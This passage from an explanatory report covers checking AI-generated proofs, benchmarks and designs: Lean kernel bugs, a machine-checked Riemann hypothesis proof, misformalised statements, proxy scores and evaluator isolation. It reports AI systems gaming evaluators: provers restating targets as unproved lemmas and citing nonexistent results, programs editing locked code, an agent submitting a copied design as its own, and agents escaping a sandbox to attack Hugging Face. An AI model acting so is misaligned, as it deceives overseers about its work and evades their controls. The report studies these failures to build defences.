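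It is uncertain whether AI systems will look for such bugs unprompted. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without explicit instructions. However, training DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did produce proofs that relied on a bug, though that bug was outside the kernel. AI has also become good at finding kernel bugs when asked, so it would be unwise to rely on a generator being unable to find them.

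Breitner responded by building a checker with a proof of its own correctness. His first attempt, in July 2026, modified nanoda to justify each step in set theory. This worked on a large part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow. A later program, con-leche, has a single proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, so it does not have to justify each step. That proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent, covers both the kind of programming error behind the Collatz disproof and the possibility of a contradiction in Lean's logic. Users still have to trust the machine and, because con-leche is written in Lean, Lean's compiler and runtime.

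### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche had only just been finished when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much larger proof on 20 November 2026. It was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The positions of the zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are distributed.

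Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* gives Alpöge's estimate that the argument would fill more than 250,000 pages in ordinary language. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, nearly seven times as many as in all of Mathlib. No one has read all of them. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

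The next day, a joint statement declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library, endorsed it. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers four questions that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had proposed nine days earlier for any claim that Lean has checked a proof:

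1. Is the formal statement correct? The proof uses Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained identical files.
3. Does it prove that statement? Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement that relies only on Mathlib, and found an exact match.
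4. Is the proof valid? Several kernels, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Even the second question takes some effort to answer at this scale. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard describes running out of memory while compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, then borrowing a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Successful compilation would have been weak evidence by itself, because the proof used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the flaw that Trail of Bits found. The main checks therefore used an export of the proof, a 61.6-gigabyte file that contains only logical expressions and cannot run code.

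Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log of one set of checks, run at MIT with the help of Claude Code. The audit found only the three standard axioms. The kernels gave these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted all |
| Official kernel | full export | still running on 22 November |
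| nanoda | full export | accepted in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted all, five of them only with a higher limit on computing steps |
| con-leche | full export | accepted in about 3 minutes |

The version of con-leche that came with the latest Lean release had given no verdict because it did not support one of the definitions in the proof. Sutherland used a newer version that did.

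The joint statement of 21 November lists the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export. But *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland was still running that kernel on the full file a day later. Both accounts may be right, since other people were also running checks. Either way, the official kernel had accepted every module separately.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. The Collatz disproof shows that this can happen with two checkers. Here, the same proof would have to exploit flaws in at least four programs, one of which comes with a proof that it accepts nothing false. Nobody has found any sign of such an exploit, and Sutherland put the chance of anything odd at roughly zero. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis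 de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet.

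## What if the formal statement is not the one that was meant?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot confirm that the statement matches what people meant, because a person or a language model had to translate it from words. A formal statement that differs from the intended one is a misformalisation. Any accepted proof of it is still correct, but the theorem may be trivial or concern something else.

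### Two small mistakes

Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtracting one from another has to give a natural number, so 2 − 3 is 0. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, describe an exercise that this rule spoils. It comes from FormalMath, a benchmark of 5,560 problems for theorem provers. M is the set of all numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. The task is to prove that N contains all of M and something more. Lean does the subtraction before it adds the 5, so small values of b go wrong:

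| b | b² − 4b + 5 on paper | The same formula in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the informal statement, N contains 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and M contains the same numbers except 1, so the claim is true. In the Lean version, N starts at 5 and lacks 2, which is in M. The claim is therefore false, and no prover can prove it.

Another FormalMath problem became too easy. It concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … in which, for every positive n, the terms whose positions divide n add up to 2ⁿ. The sequence starts 2, 2, 6, 12, and the task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version also requires the sum to be 2ⁿ for n = 0. Lean's library gives 0 an empty list of divisors, so the sum is 0, but 2⁰ is 1. No sequence can meet this condition, so any conclusion follows from it. A prover can finish in a few lines without any number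 theory, and could use the same lines to prove that n never divides aₙ.

### How common are such defects?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used Lean benchmarks. Several of these circulate in modified copies, which brought the total to 13 versions and 10,318 problems. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, mostly about arithmetic that Lean defines in a way people may not expect:

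| Main types of warning | Number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Possible division by zero | 1,518 | 2/0 is 0 |
| Subtraction of natural numbers | 796 | 2 − 3 is 0 |
| Function outside its usual range | 540 | √−1 is 0 |
| Division of whole numbers | 538 | 7/2 is 3 |
| Unsound axiom | 199 | a prover can cite the claim as its own proof |
| Counterexample found | 79 | the statement is false |

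Many of the warnings are harmless, for example because another part of the statement rules out zero. The software confirmed a real defect for 398 of the warnings. Neither number is an error rate, because both include repeated copies of the same defect and the software cannot detect a condition that an author forgot.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) provides better evidence. It describes Google DeepMind's public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors have corrected 291 misformalisations so far. An audit of 100 statements, none of them open problems, found at least 14 that did not match their source. Seven of these were still valid problems of at least the original difficulty, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

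Defects in formal statements can lower or raise a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with proven defects, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the scores.

Formal statements can be defective even for conjectures about whole-number sequences, which should be safer because they involve few complicated definitions. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemini to translate 492 such conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) turned these into a benchmark, on which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to settle 147. When Adamczewski rechecked the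 proofs with Comparator, it rejected the proofs for five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs on which the first checker had run out of resources, so the score became 144. Adamczewski did not review the other statements and expects some of them are wrong too.

### Provers find the defective statements first

A small share of misformalised statements can account for a large share of the results. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 open problems are misformalised, and that a prover settles half of these but only 2% of the others, because the others are hard. It then settles 25 misformalised statements and 19 correct ones, so 57% of its apparent discoveries are about the wrong statement. If a stronger prover settles 80% of the misformalised statements and 40% of the correct ones, that share falls to about 10%.

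These numbers are invented, but *Formal Conjectures* reports the same effect. Its maintainers regularly run provers on the whole collection and mostly find misformalisations when they inspect the results. They therefore check the statement by hand whenever a prover settles an open problem.

### Erdős problem 124

In the best-known case, from late November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 to Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem prover, which found a proof within hours. The problem had been open for almost 30 years.

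It starts from a set of different whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, all at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1.

The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of entries from the list of all powers of 3, 4 and 7, using each entry at most once.

The difficulty depends on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1. If it does, a known result called Brown's criterion settles the question. The criterion says that if each entry in a sorted, endless list is at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier entries, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. Take any entry x. If dᵐ is the largest power of d below x, the powers of d up to that point add up to

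1 + d + … + dᵐ = (dᵐ⁺¹ − 1)/(d − 1) ≥ (x − 1)/(d − 1),

because dᵐ⁺¹ is at least x. Adding this up over all the numbers d₁, …, dᵣ gives at least x − 1, so the criterion holds.

Without the zeroth powers, each of the r numbers contributes 1 less, and the argument breaks down. For 3, 4 and 7, the list now starts 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, and no selection adds up to 15. The problem also needs d₁, …, dᵣ to have no common factor, because if they were all even, for instance, every sum would be even. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed this harder version in 1996 and proved it for 3, 4 and 7, according to a copy of the problem's web page at primereboot.pages.dev. Erdős published the problem twice more in 1997, without the common-factor condition. Aristotle proved the version with the zeroth powers.

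Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), in the Lean community's chat archive, records the first reactions to an AI solution of Erdős problem 124. Kevin Buzzard wrote that somebody who knew the problem had to confirm that the Lean statement was right before anyone got excited. A few hours later Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, wrote that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one place. But Bloom added that it was the easier of two versions, about as hard as a competition problem, and that the solution seemed to have no bearing on the harder one. He speculated that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in 1997. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as saying that Erdős had omitted "a key hypothesis".

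Bloom's account of this seems more accurate than that of Ammanamanchi and colleagues, who call it a misformalisation. The Lean statement at first contained an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof did not use it. The more important gap was between what Erdős wrote in 1997 and what he may have meant, and nobody could have found it by comparing the Lean statement with the 1997 text. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now gives the two versions as separate theorems.

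Problem 480 is a plainer case of mistranslation. Its Lean statement mistakenly required m rather than n to be nonzero, and Aristotle used the error to find a trivial proof, as the mathematician John Baez reported.

Sometimes a single ambiguous word is enough. The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. If that share never settles down, mathematicians use the upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, or the lower density, the lowest. Part (i) of problem 741 concerns a set A for which the sums of two members have positive density. It asks whether A can always be split into two parts so that the sums within each part have positive density too. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their prover on this problem, and Adamczewski and Bloom summarise where each reading stood when they wrote in 2026:

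| Meaning of "density" | Answer |
|---|---|
| Exact density | no |
| Upper density | yes |
| Lower density | open |

### Verified software

A program's formal statement is its specification. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

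The test of lean-zip, the compression library where the only memory error Claude found was in Lean's runtime, also turned up a fault that the specification did not cover. One of the library's main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (Lean's developers later presented a version that lets the caller choose a size limit.) This theorem would also hold if both programs returned their input unchanged, but other proofs cover the compression format.

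*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes a crash in a library's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorem covered. The header of a 156-byte file gave the size of its data as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes, and the library crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The standard unzip program first checks the stated size against the actual size of the file. The verified parts of the library held up well. Similarly, a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler, found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation code.

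Weak specifications are a greater risk when the generator writes them, because it then controls part of its own evaluator. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that when their prover got stuck, it often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the target in slightly different words, even after they had told it not to. It also relied on "known" results that did not exist. None of this counted as a proof, because the researchers had fixed the target statement and the prover had to prove every lemma. A system that chose its own target could have declared the easy part to be the theorem.

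Language models also make simple mistakes when they translate, and Lean can miss some of them. If a model misspells a variable's name, Lean may treat the misspelling as a new variable and compile the file without reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning off the feature that allows this.

### Ways to check a statement

One check is to look for a proof of the statement's negation. This exposes statements that are false by mistake, like the one about M and N, but a disproof can also be a real discovery, so somebody has to work out which it is. The check can't expose a statement that is true but too easy. For those, a prover can try to show that the statement's conditions contradict each other, and people can be suspicious of any very short proof of an old problem.

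A second check is to test the statement on known cases. A test that N contains 2 would have failed at once. Tsoukalas and colleagues required their prover to show that each formal definition gave the first few terms of its sequence before attempting the conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 small test statements, nearly all with proofs. Like software tests, these can miss errors, since a definition can be right for the first ten terms and wrong later. They also check definitions better than they check the claims built on them.

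In back-translation, a language model is given only the formal statement and puts it into words, and somebody compares the result with the original. This can reveal a missing condition. But the model might well describe b² − 4b + 5 as an ordinary formula, repeating the first translator's mistake.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested a more direct method, where a model sees both versions and looks for a specific type of error. On 92 problems labelled in advance, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. It was much worse at finding mistranslations than at finding missing conditions or wrong definitions. At this accuracy, the method can narrow down what an expert has to read but cannot replace the expert, though newer models may do better.

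The three cases described in detail above need different checks:

| Check | Sets M and N | Impossible condition at n = 0 | Problem 124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the negation | finds it | misses it | misses it |
| Look for contradictory conditions | misses it | finds it | misses it |
| Test small cases | finds it if b = 1 is tested | finds it if n = 0 is tested | misses it |
| Question a very short proof | misses it | finds it | finds it |

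An expert reader could find all three, and usually has only a few lines of Lean to study, however long the proof is. But the reader has to know Lean's conventions as well as the mathematics, and few people know both. For FrontierMath Erdős, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 of their 68 statements from *Formal Conjectures*. Where that collection offered several versions, Bloom chose the one that best represented the problem. An AI system translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) says that the company's staff are not Lean experts, that errors may remain in these 18, and that it is seeking further review. The accuracy of all 68 has since become more important, because people and AI systems had solved 17 of them by late October, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page.

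It also helps to settle the formal statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, its Lean proof used the statement already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as notation. The collection also contained the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. After Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026, a formal proof confirmed that it disproves the existing statement.

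### Why a machine cannot do the last step alone

A program that checks whether a formal statement matches an intention needs the intention in a form it can process. Writing the intention down formally produces another formal statement, which may also fail to match what was meant. A machine can prove that two formal statements are equivalent. This is useful when two people translate a problem independently, because if their versions are not equivalent, at least one of them is wrong or the problem is ambiguous. But if both people misread a term such as "density" in the same way, their versions can be proved equivalent even though both are wrong.

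A language model can compare a formal statement with the problem's original wording, but it will sometimes accept a wrong translation, and the wording may not make clear which formal statement was meant. Quanta Magazine reports that Erdős stated some problems ambiguously and that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

Sometimes the person who posed a problem can say which version they meant. Problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two families of functions are the same. Tsoukalas and colleagues' prover solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the researchers that the question was about complex-valued ones. They found a likely counterexample for that version, and the prover confirmed it. Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version of problem 124 he meant.

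## How well do computed scores predict results in the world?

A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid because validity depends only on the proof's text. But whether a protein sticks to its target depends on chemistry, and no program can determine that from the protein's description. A search for such a protein therefore has to score candidates with a proxy, a quantity that a computer can calculate in place of the goal. The proxy may come from a simulator (which imitates a system step by step), a physical model (which calculates the forces involved), or a learned predictor (which generalises from past measurements). Any of these can make wrong predictions even when its code has no bugs.

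### Selection leaves the tested range

Suppose a field yields 10x − x² tonnes when a farmer applies x units of fertiliser. A researcher who does not know this measures the yield at x = 0, 1 and 2 and fits a straight line, 8x + 1/3. Within the measured range, the line is never wrong by more than 0.7 tonnes. A program then uses it to choose the best amount between 0 and 10:

| Fertiliser | Predicted yield | Actual yield |
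|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 2 | 16.3 | 16 |
| 5 | 40.3 | 25 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 0 |

The program picks 10 and the field yields nothing. An amount chosen at random would have yielded 16.7 tonnes on average.

This is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A search for something better than every known case usually has to go beyond the known cases, where nobody has compared the proxy with reality. Restricting the program to the measured range would prevent the disaster, but the program would then choose 2 instead of the best amount, 5.

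### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is a case where the proxy held up. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns each incoming job to a machine. If a machine runs out of memory while some of its processors are free, no other job can use those processors, and engineers call them stranded. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that ranks machines so as to avoid this. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The formula that Novikov and colleagues published is

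score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, two machines might compare like this:

| Free on the machine | c | m | Score | Left after the job starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| 4 processors, 8 GB | 0.5 | 1 | −4 | 2 processors, no memory |

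The formula prefers the first machine. The second would end up with two stranded processors.

A simulator scored each candidate formula on historical snapshots of the workloads and capacity of Google's machines. The team then tested the winner on more recent workloads that the search had not seen. It beat the existing rule, so Google deployed it on all its machines, where it recovers a measured 0.7% of computing capacity. Novikov and colleagues write that this measurement confirmed the simulator's results, but they don't report the simulator's figure, so readers can't tell how close the two were.

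Several things probably helped. The simulator worked from records of the real system, and new workloads tend to resemble recent ones. The formula uses only two numbers, so it is unlikely to have overfitted the snapshots. Borg also applies the formula only to machines that can run the job, so a bad formula could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to an unsuitable machine.

In another task, AlphaEvolve looked for a faster way to divide up the matrix multiplications used in training Google's Gemini models, and timed each candidate on real chips instead of in a simulator. The team used half of their collected matrix sizes in the search and kept the rest for a final test. Even an exact measurement can be a proxy for a larger goal. The winner made this operation 23% faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%, presumably because the operation is a small part of the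 training.

### Molecules and a second predictor

Drug designers often score molecules with a predictor trained on the results of earlier laboratory tests. In 2019, Renz and colleagues examined how much of a high score is specific to the predictor used in the search. They split a set of tested molecules in half, trained one predictor on each half, and ran a search for new molecules that scored well on the first predictor. The second predictor gave these molecules lower scores, though both scores should have been high if the molecules really had the desired effect. A third predictor, trained on the same half as the first but with different random choices, also gave lower scores. This suggests that part of the increase in score during the search came from the random choices made in training the first predictor.

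Langevin and colleagues argued in 2022 that the search had not caused the difference between the predictors' scores, because the predictors had already scored molecules in the original data differently. With better predictors, the designed molecules scored well on both. This is encouraging for anyone with plenty of good data. But both groups checked predictors against other predictors, so neither experiment shows how many of the molecules would have worked.

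### Protein designs in the laboratory

Protein designers can check computed scores against experimental results, because laboratories now make and test hundreds of designs at a time. A common task is to design a binder, a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a protein that some cancers use to evade the immune system. One program generates a shape for the binder, and another generates a sequence of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold then predicts how the binder and target would fit together, and the designers keep the candidates whose predictions have high confidence scores.

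In November 2026, OpenAI published results for proteins that its general-purpose model GPT-6.2 had helped design to bind to five targets. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate the proteins' shapes, while specialised models proposed the sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 322 designs selected and tested, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. More than half of the successful designs were for IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA.

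Designs closer to known proteins mostly did better. When GPT-6.2 proposed new sequences for existing binders, 109 of 189 bound (58%), though for one of the three targets only 8 of 59 did (14%). Among designs for three entirely new shapes, 14 of 107 bound (13%).

OpenAI largely uses computed scores to compare its models with specialised ones. On a set of 30 design problems, 43.7% of an internal model's designs met criteria checked by computer, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. In an earlier account of its work on proteins, OpenAI called computer evaluations of protein models "often of limited value", because a better score may not make a model more useful in practice.

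Other design systems have higher reported rates of binding in the laboratory. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10–64% for small binders, depending on the target, and Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) reports 36–88% for designs by the research organisation Biohub. These figures do not show which system is best, because the targets differ and, as OpenAI points out, the rate also depends on how strictly designers filter their candidates and what counts as binding. Computed scores are also hard to compare across studies because groups calculate them differently, as Liu, Ren and colleagues note in *ProtDBench* (2026).

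A fairer comparison is possible for designs by Anthropic's Claude models. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes how the models ran open-source design tools against 16 targets without human help on any design decision. Results for 15 targets were usable, and 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%). One of the two testing laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, had held open competitions for some of the same targets and measured the entries in the same way. Counting binders by the competitions' rule gives:

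| Target | Claude's designs that bound | Competition entries that bound |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 65 of 90 (72%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 23 of 90 (26%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv Bio writes that Claude surpassed the success rates in all of Adaptyv's competitions, but for the last two targets the difference could easily be due to chance. Claude also had access to reports or results from four of the competitions, including those for the first four targets in the table. Even so, success rates depended heavily on the target. The same models, using much the same scoring method, succeeded with most of their designs for TREM2 and almost none for 15-PGDH.

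### What the confidence scores predicted

Claude ranked its 30 designs for each target, relying mainly on the structure predictors' confidence. In the three largest campaigns, 49% of the designs ranked first bound, compared with 28% of all the designs. The score was therefore worth having for choosing among designs for a single target. It gave much less warning that a whole target would fail:

| Target | Median confidence score | Designs that bound |
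|---|---|---|
| VEGF-A | 0.72 | 54 of 90 |
| Nipah virus protein G | 0.72 | 19 of 90 |
| BBF-14 | 0.68–0.70 | 3 of 90 |
| Maltose-binding protein | 0.68–0.70 | 0 of 90 |

Shanehsazzadeh's data also show that a score can become worse at ranking designs once designers have selected on it. Average precision measures how well a score puts binders at the top of a list. At each binder, one takes the share of designs up to that point that are binders, then averages these shares. A list that runs binder, failure, binder gets (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. On a public set of 3,532 designs, of which 11% were binders, three predictors together reached 0.66. On Claude's own designs, which it had chosen using these predictors, they reached only 0.52, even though a random order would have given 0.31.

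This is expected, because designs that passed the same filter have similar scores, so those scores do little to distinguish them. Seven predictors that weren't used in Claude's ranking did slightly better on the same designs, at 0.57. That fits the experiment with molecules, but the difference is small, and seven predictors might do better than three anyway.

Some failures have a likely explanation. In *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors*, designs from one pipeline contained unusually high amounts of alanine, a small amino acid. The researchers think this made the designs fit their targets loosely, even though the designs passed the other recommended computer checks. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* describes an antibody fragment that attached to the right part of a coronavirus protein but in the wrong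 orientation. AlphaFold3, a newer predictor, would have rejected it.

A predictor's confidence score is its estimate of its own accuracy, and that estimate can be too high. Technology Networks' *Blind Spots Revealed in AI Tools for Protein Structure Prediction* reports a 2026 study by George Makhatadze in which every tool tested overestimated its own accuracy. AlphaFold2 and another widely used tool gave implausible structures for altered sequences. A design search constantly produces unfamiliar sequences, so it is likely to run into such errors.

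A laboratory result is also a proxy, though a much better one than a computed score. Adaptyv Bio and the second laboratory agreed on 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. A protein that binds may still do nothing useful, and Shanehsazzadeh tested no design for its biological effect. Biohub did test its binders for PD-L1, the protein that helps cancers evade the immune system, this way. They restored immune cells' signalling in the laboratory, but this doesn't show whether they would help a patient.

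### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using a model of the world to give AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of harm. The world model describes how a system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

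Suppose an AI system controls the inlet of a water tank that holds 100 litres and now contains 30. The specification is that the tank must never overflow, and in the world model, water enters at no more than 3 litres a minute. The system plans to open the inlet for 20 minutes. At most 60 litres can enter, so the level can't exceed 90, and the plan is safe. This proof covers every pattern of flow up to the limit, while test runs would cover only the patterns tried.

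The main argument for requiring proof is that tests can miss cases, and it is strongest when something is actively looking for those cases. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points to an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents escaped an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested. The agents combined previously unknown flaws to get out and attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim conclude that only a proof can show that a system is safe, because a single successful attack shows that it is unsafe, however many attacks failed before.

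The main objection is that the proof does not show whether the world model is right. If a surge in pressure sends 4 litres a minute into the tank, the total will reach 110 litres after 20 minutes and the tank will overflow, even though the proof contains no mistake. The specification can also be inadequate, since a system that never opens the inlet will never cause an overflow but will leave everyone without water. Kang and Kim accept this objection but still defend the use of proofs. They argue that a proof moves the risk to four places: the verifier, the logical theory it uses, the definition of safety, and the match between the model and the real system. An adversary can attack that match directly.

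The chance that the world model is wrong can easily outweigh the risk that a proof allows. Suppose a proof limits the probability of disaster to one in a million, provided the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, and nothing limits the danger in that case, the overall limit is about 1%, and it would still be about 1% if the proof's limit were one in a billion.

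Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need only describe what matters for the specification, in as much detail as the use requires, and that it should if possible err on the side of caution where the facts are uncertain. For the tank, it could assume up to 5 litres a minute, which limits the plan to 14 minutes but allows for the surge. They add that the guarantee can cover a set of world models instead of one, so the designers don't have to know which is right.

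These replies are convincing for a tank, and for other machines whose surroundings engineers understand well. They are weaker for an AI system that deals with people, runs businesses or does research. Its designers would have to list the ways it could cause harm, and a model conservative enough to cover harms they missed might rule out nearly every useful action. A set of world models helps only if at least one is close enough to the truth.

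Proofs have become much less of an obstacle since 2024, because AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long. The world models are harder to judge. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to use, since errors can also enter through what the system observes, remembers or does. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that a program can verify, and correct them as they gain experience. It cites early results in which researchers could measure the error introduced by simplifying a world model. A safety guarantee would also require that error to stay small in situations the agent has not yet met, including those its own plans lead to.

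## Which measures restore part of the guarantee?

Without a sound evaluator, as with world models and most computed scores, people can still reduce the chance that a wrong answer passes unnoticed. The measures below work in many fields, but each addresses only some failures.

### Keep one evaluator out of the search

A held-out evaluator is a check that the search never uses and the user applies once, to the winner. It corrects for overrating because lucky results on this check could not have affected which candidate won. With 1,000 fresh tests drawn at random, the winner's measured pass rate will be within about 3 percentage points of its true rate 95% of the time. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends held-out tests for tuning machine learning software. Google's engineers checked their scheduling rule this way before deploying it.

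Holding out tests leaves the search with fewer to learn from, and a failed check leaves the user without a result. The user may then want to run the search again. Suppose the held-out check passes 5% of bad winners by chance, and every search produces a bad winner. After 20 searches, there is a 64% chance that at least one has passed. Repeating the search in this way makes the check the last stage of a resampling search, with the usual false acceptances. If the user also adjusts the search after each result, information about the held-out tests leaks into it, as with the machine learning leaderboard. Where new tests are easy to produce, using fresh ones for each check prevents this leak.

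A held-out evaluator does not help if it has the same flaw as the first one. When Poudel and colleagues searched for cache programs, the two that secretly kept the whole cache also scored highly on the full reading benchmark, which is much larger than the samples used in the search. The extra questions did not help because nobody was checking the size of the cache. The researchers called one stage of their evaluator "held-out", but its score made up three quarters of each program's fitness, so the search used it to select programs.

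### Separate the candidate from the evaluator

Fresh tests are also useless if a candidate can change how they are scored. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of AlphaEvolve's users, describes a program that defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it. If such a program runs in the same process as its evaluator, it could defeat a check on the length of its output.

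The remedy is to run the candidate in its own process and have it output plain data, such as a file of numbers. The evaluator then calculates the score from those numbers and its own copy of the problem. The evaluator needs a separate copy because a sorting program could otherwise empty the list it receives, return an empty list, and pass a check that the two lists have the same contents.

The evaluator's code also needs enforced protection. In the later cache search, the only protection was comments marking the editable block, and the model also reduced a supposedly locked data structure from 22 fields to five. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make the search software reject any edit outside the marked block. Full isolation takes more work, and sandboxes can also have flaws.

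Isolation must also cover what a generator can read. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026) searched for ways to steer spacecraft. In a pilot run, a sandboxed coding agent could read the project's files but not change them. It found the best design from an earlier search and submitted it as its own, with all 24 numbers identical. When the researchers hid the files and repeated the run, the result was 2.6 times worse. The evaluator was right to accept the copied design, because it was valid, but the first run gave no useful evidence of how well the agent could search.

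An empty working folder would not have prevented this, because the agent could still open files elsewhere by their full paths. In later runs, the sandbox allowed access only to listed files, and each run had its own home folder because the agent's software saved earlier conversations there. The researchers also compared submissions with earlier winners, but that detects only exact copies.

### Withhold information that allows a shortcut

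Sometimes the shortcut is in data that a candidate needs for its task. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, Bérczi (2026) used AlphaEvolve on a problem about singularities, which are points where a shape is not smooth, such as a crossing or a cusp. Mathematicians remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To prove that this process ends, they use a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. For some number systems, nobody knows such a function in four or more dimensions.

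Bérczi's evaluator simulated up to 30 blow-ups of each test shape and checked that the rank kept reaching new lows. In early runs, some functions used signals that change with time, such as the number of components that earlier blow-ups had created. The simplest exploit of this kind is

rank = 30 − (number of blow-ups so far).

This falls at every step of the simulation, but it would do the same for a process that never ends.

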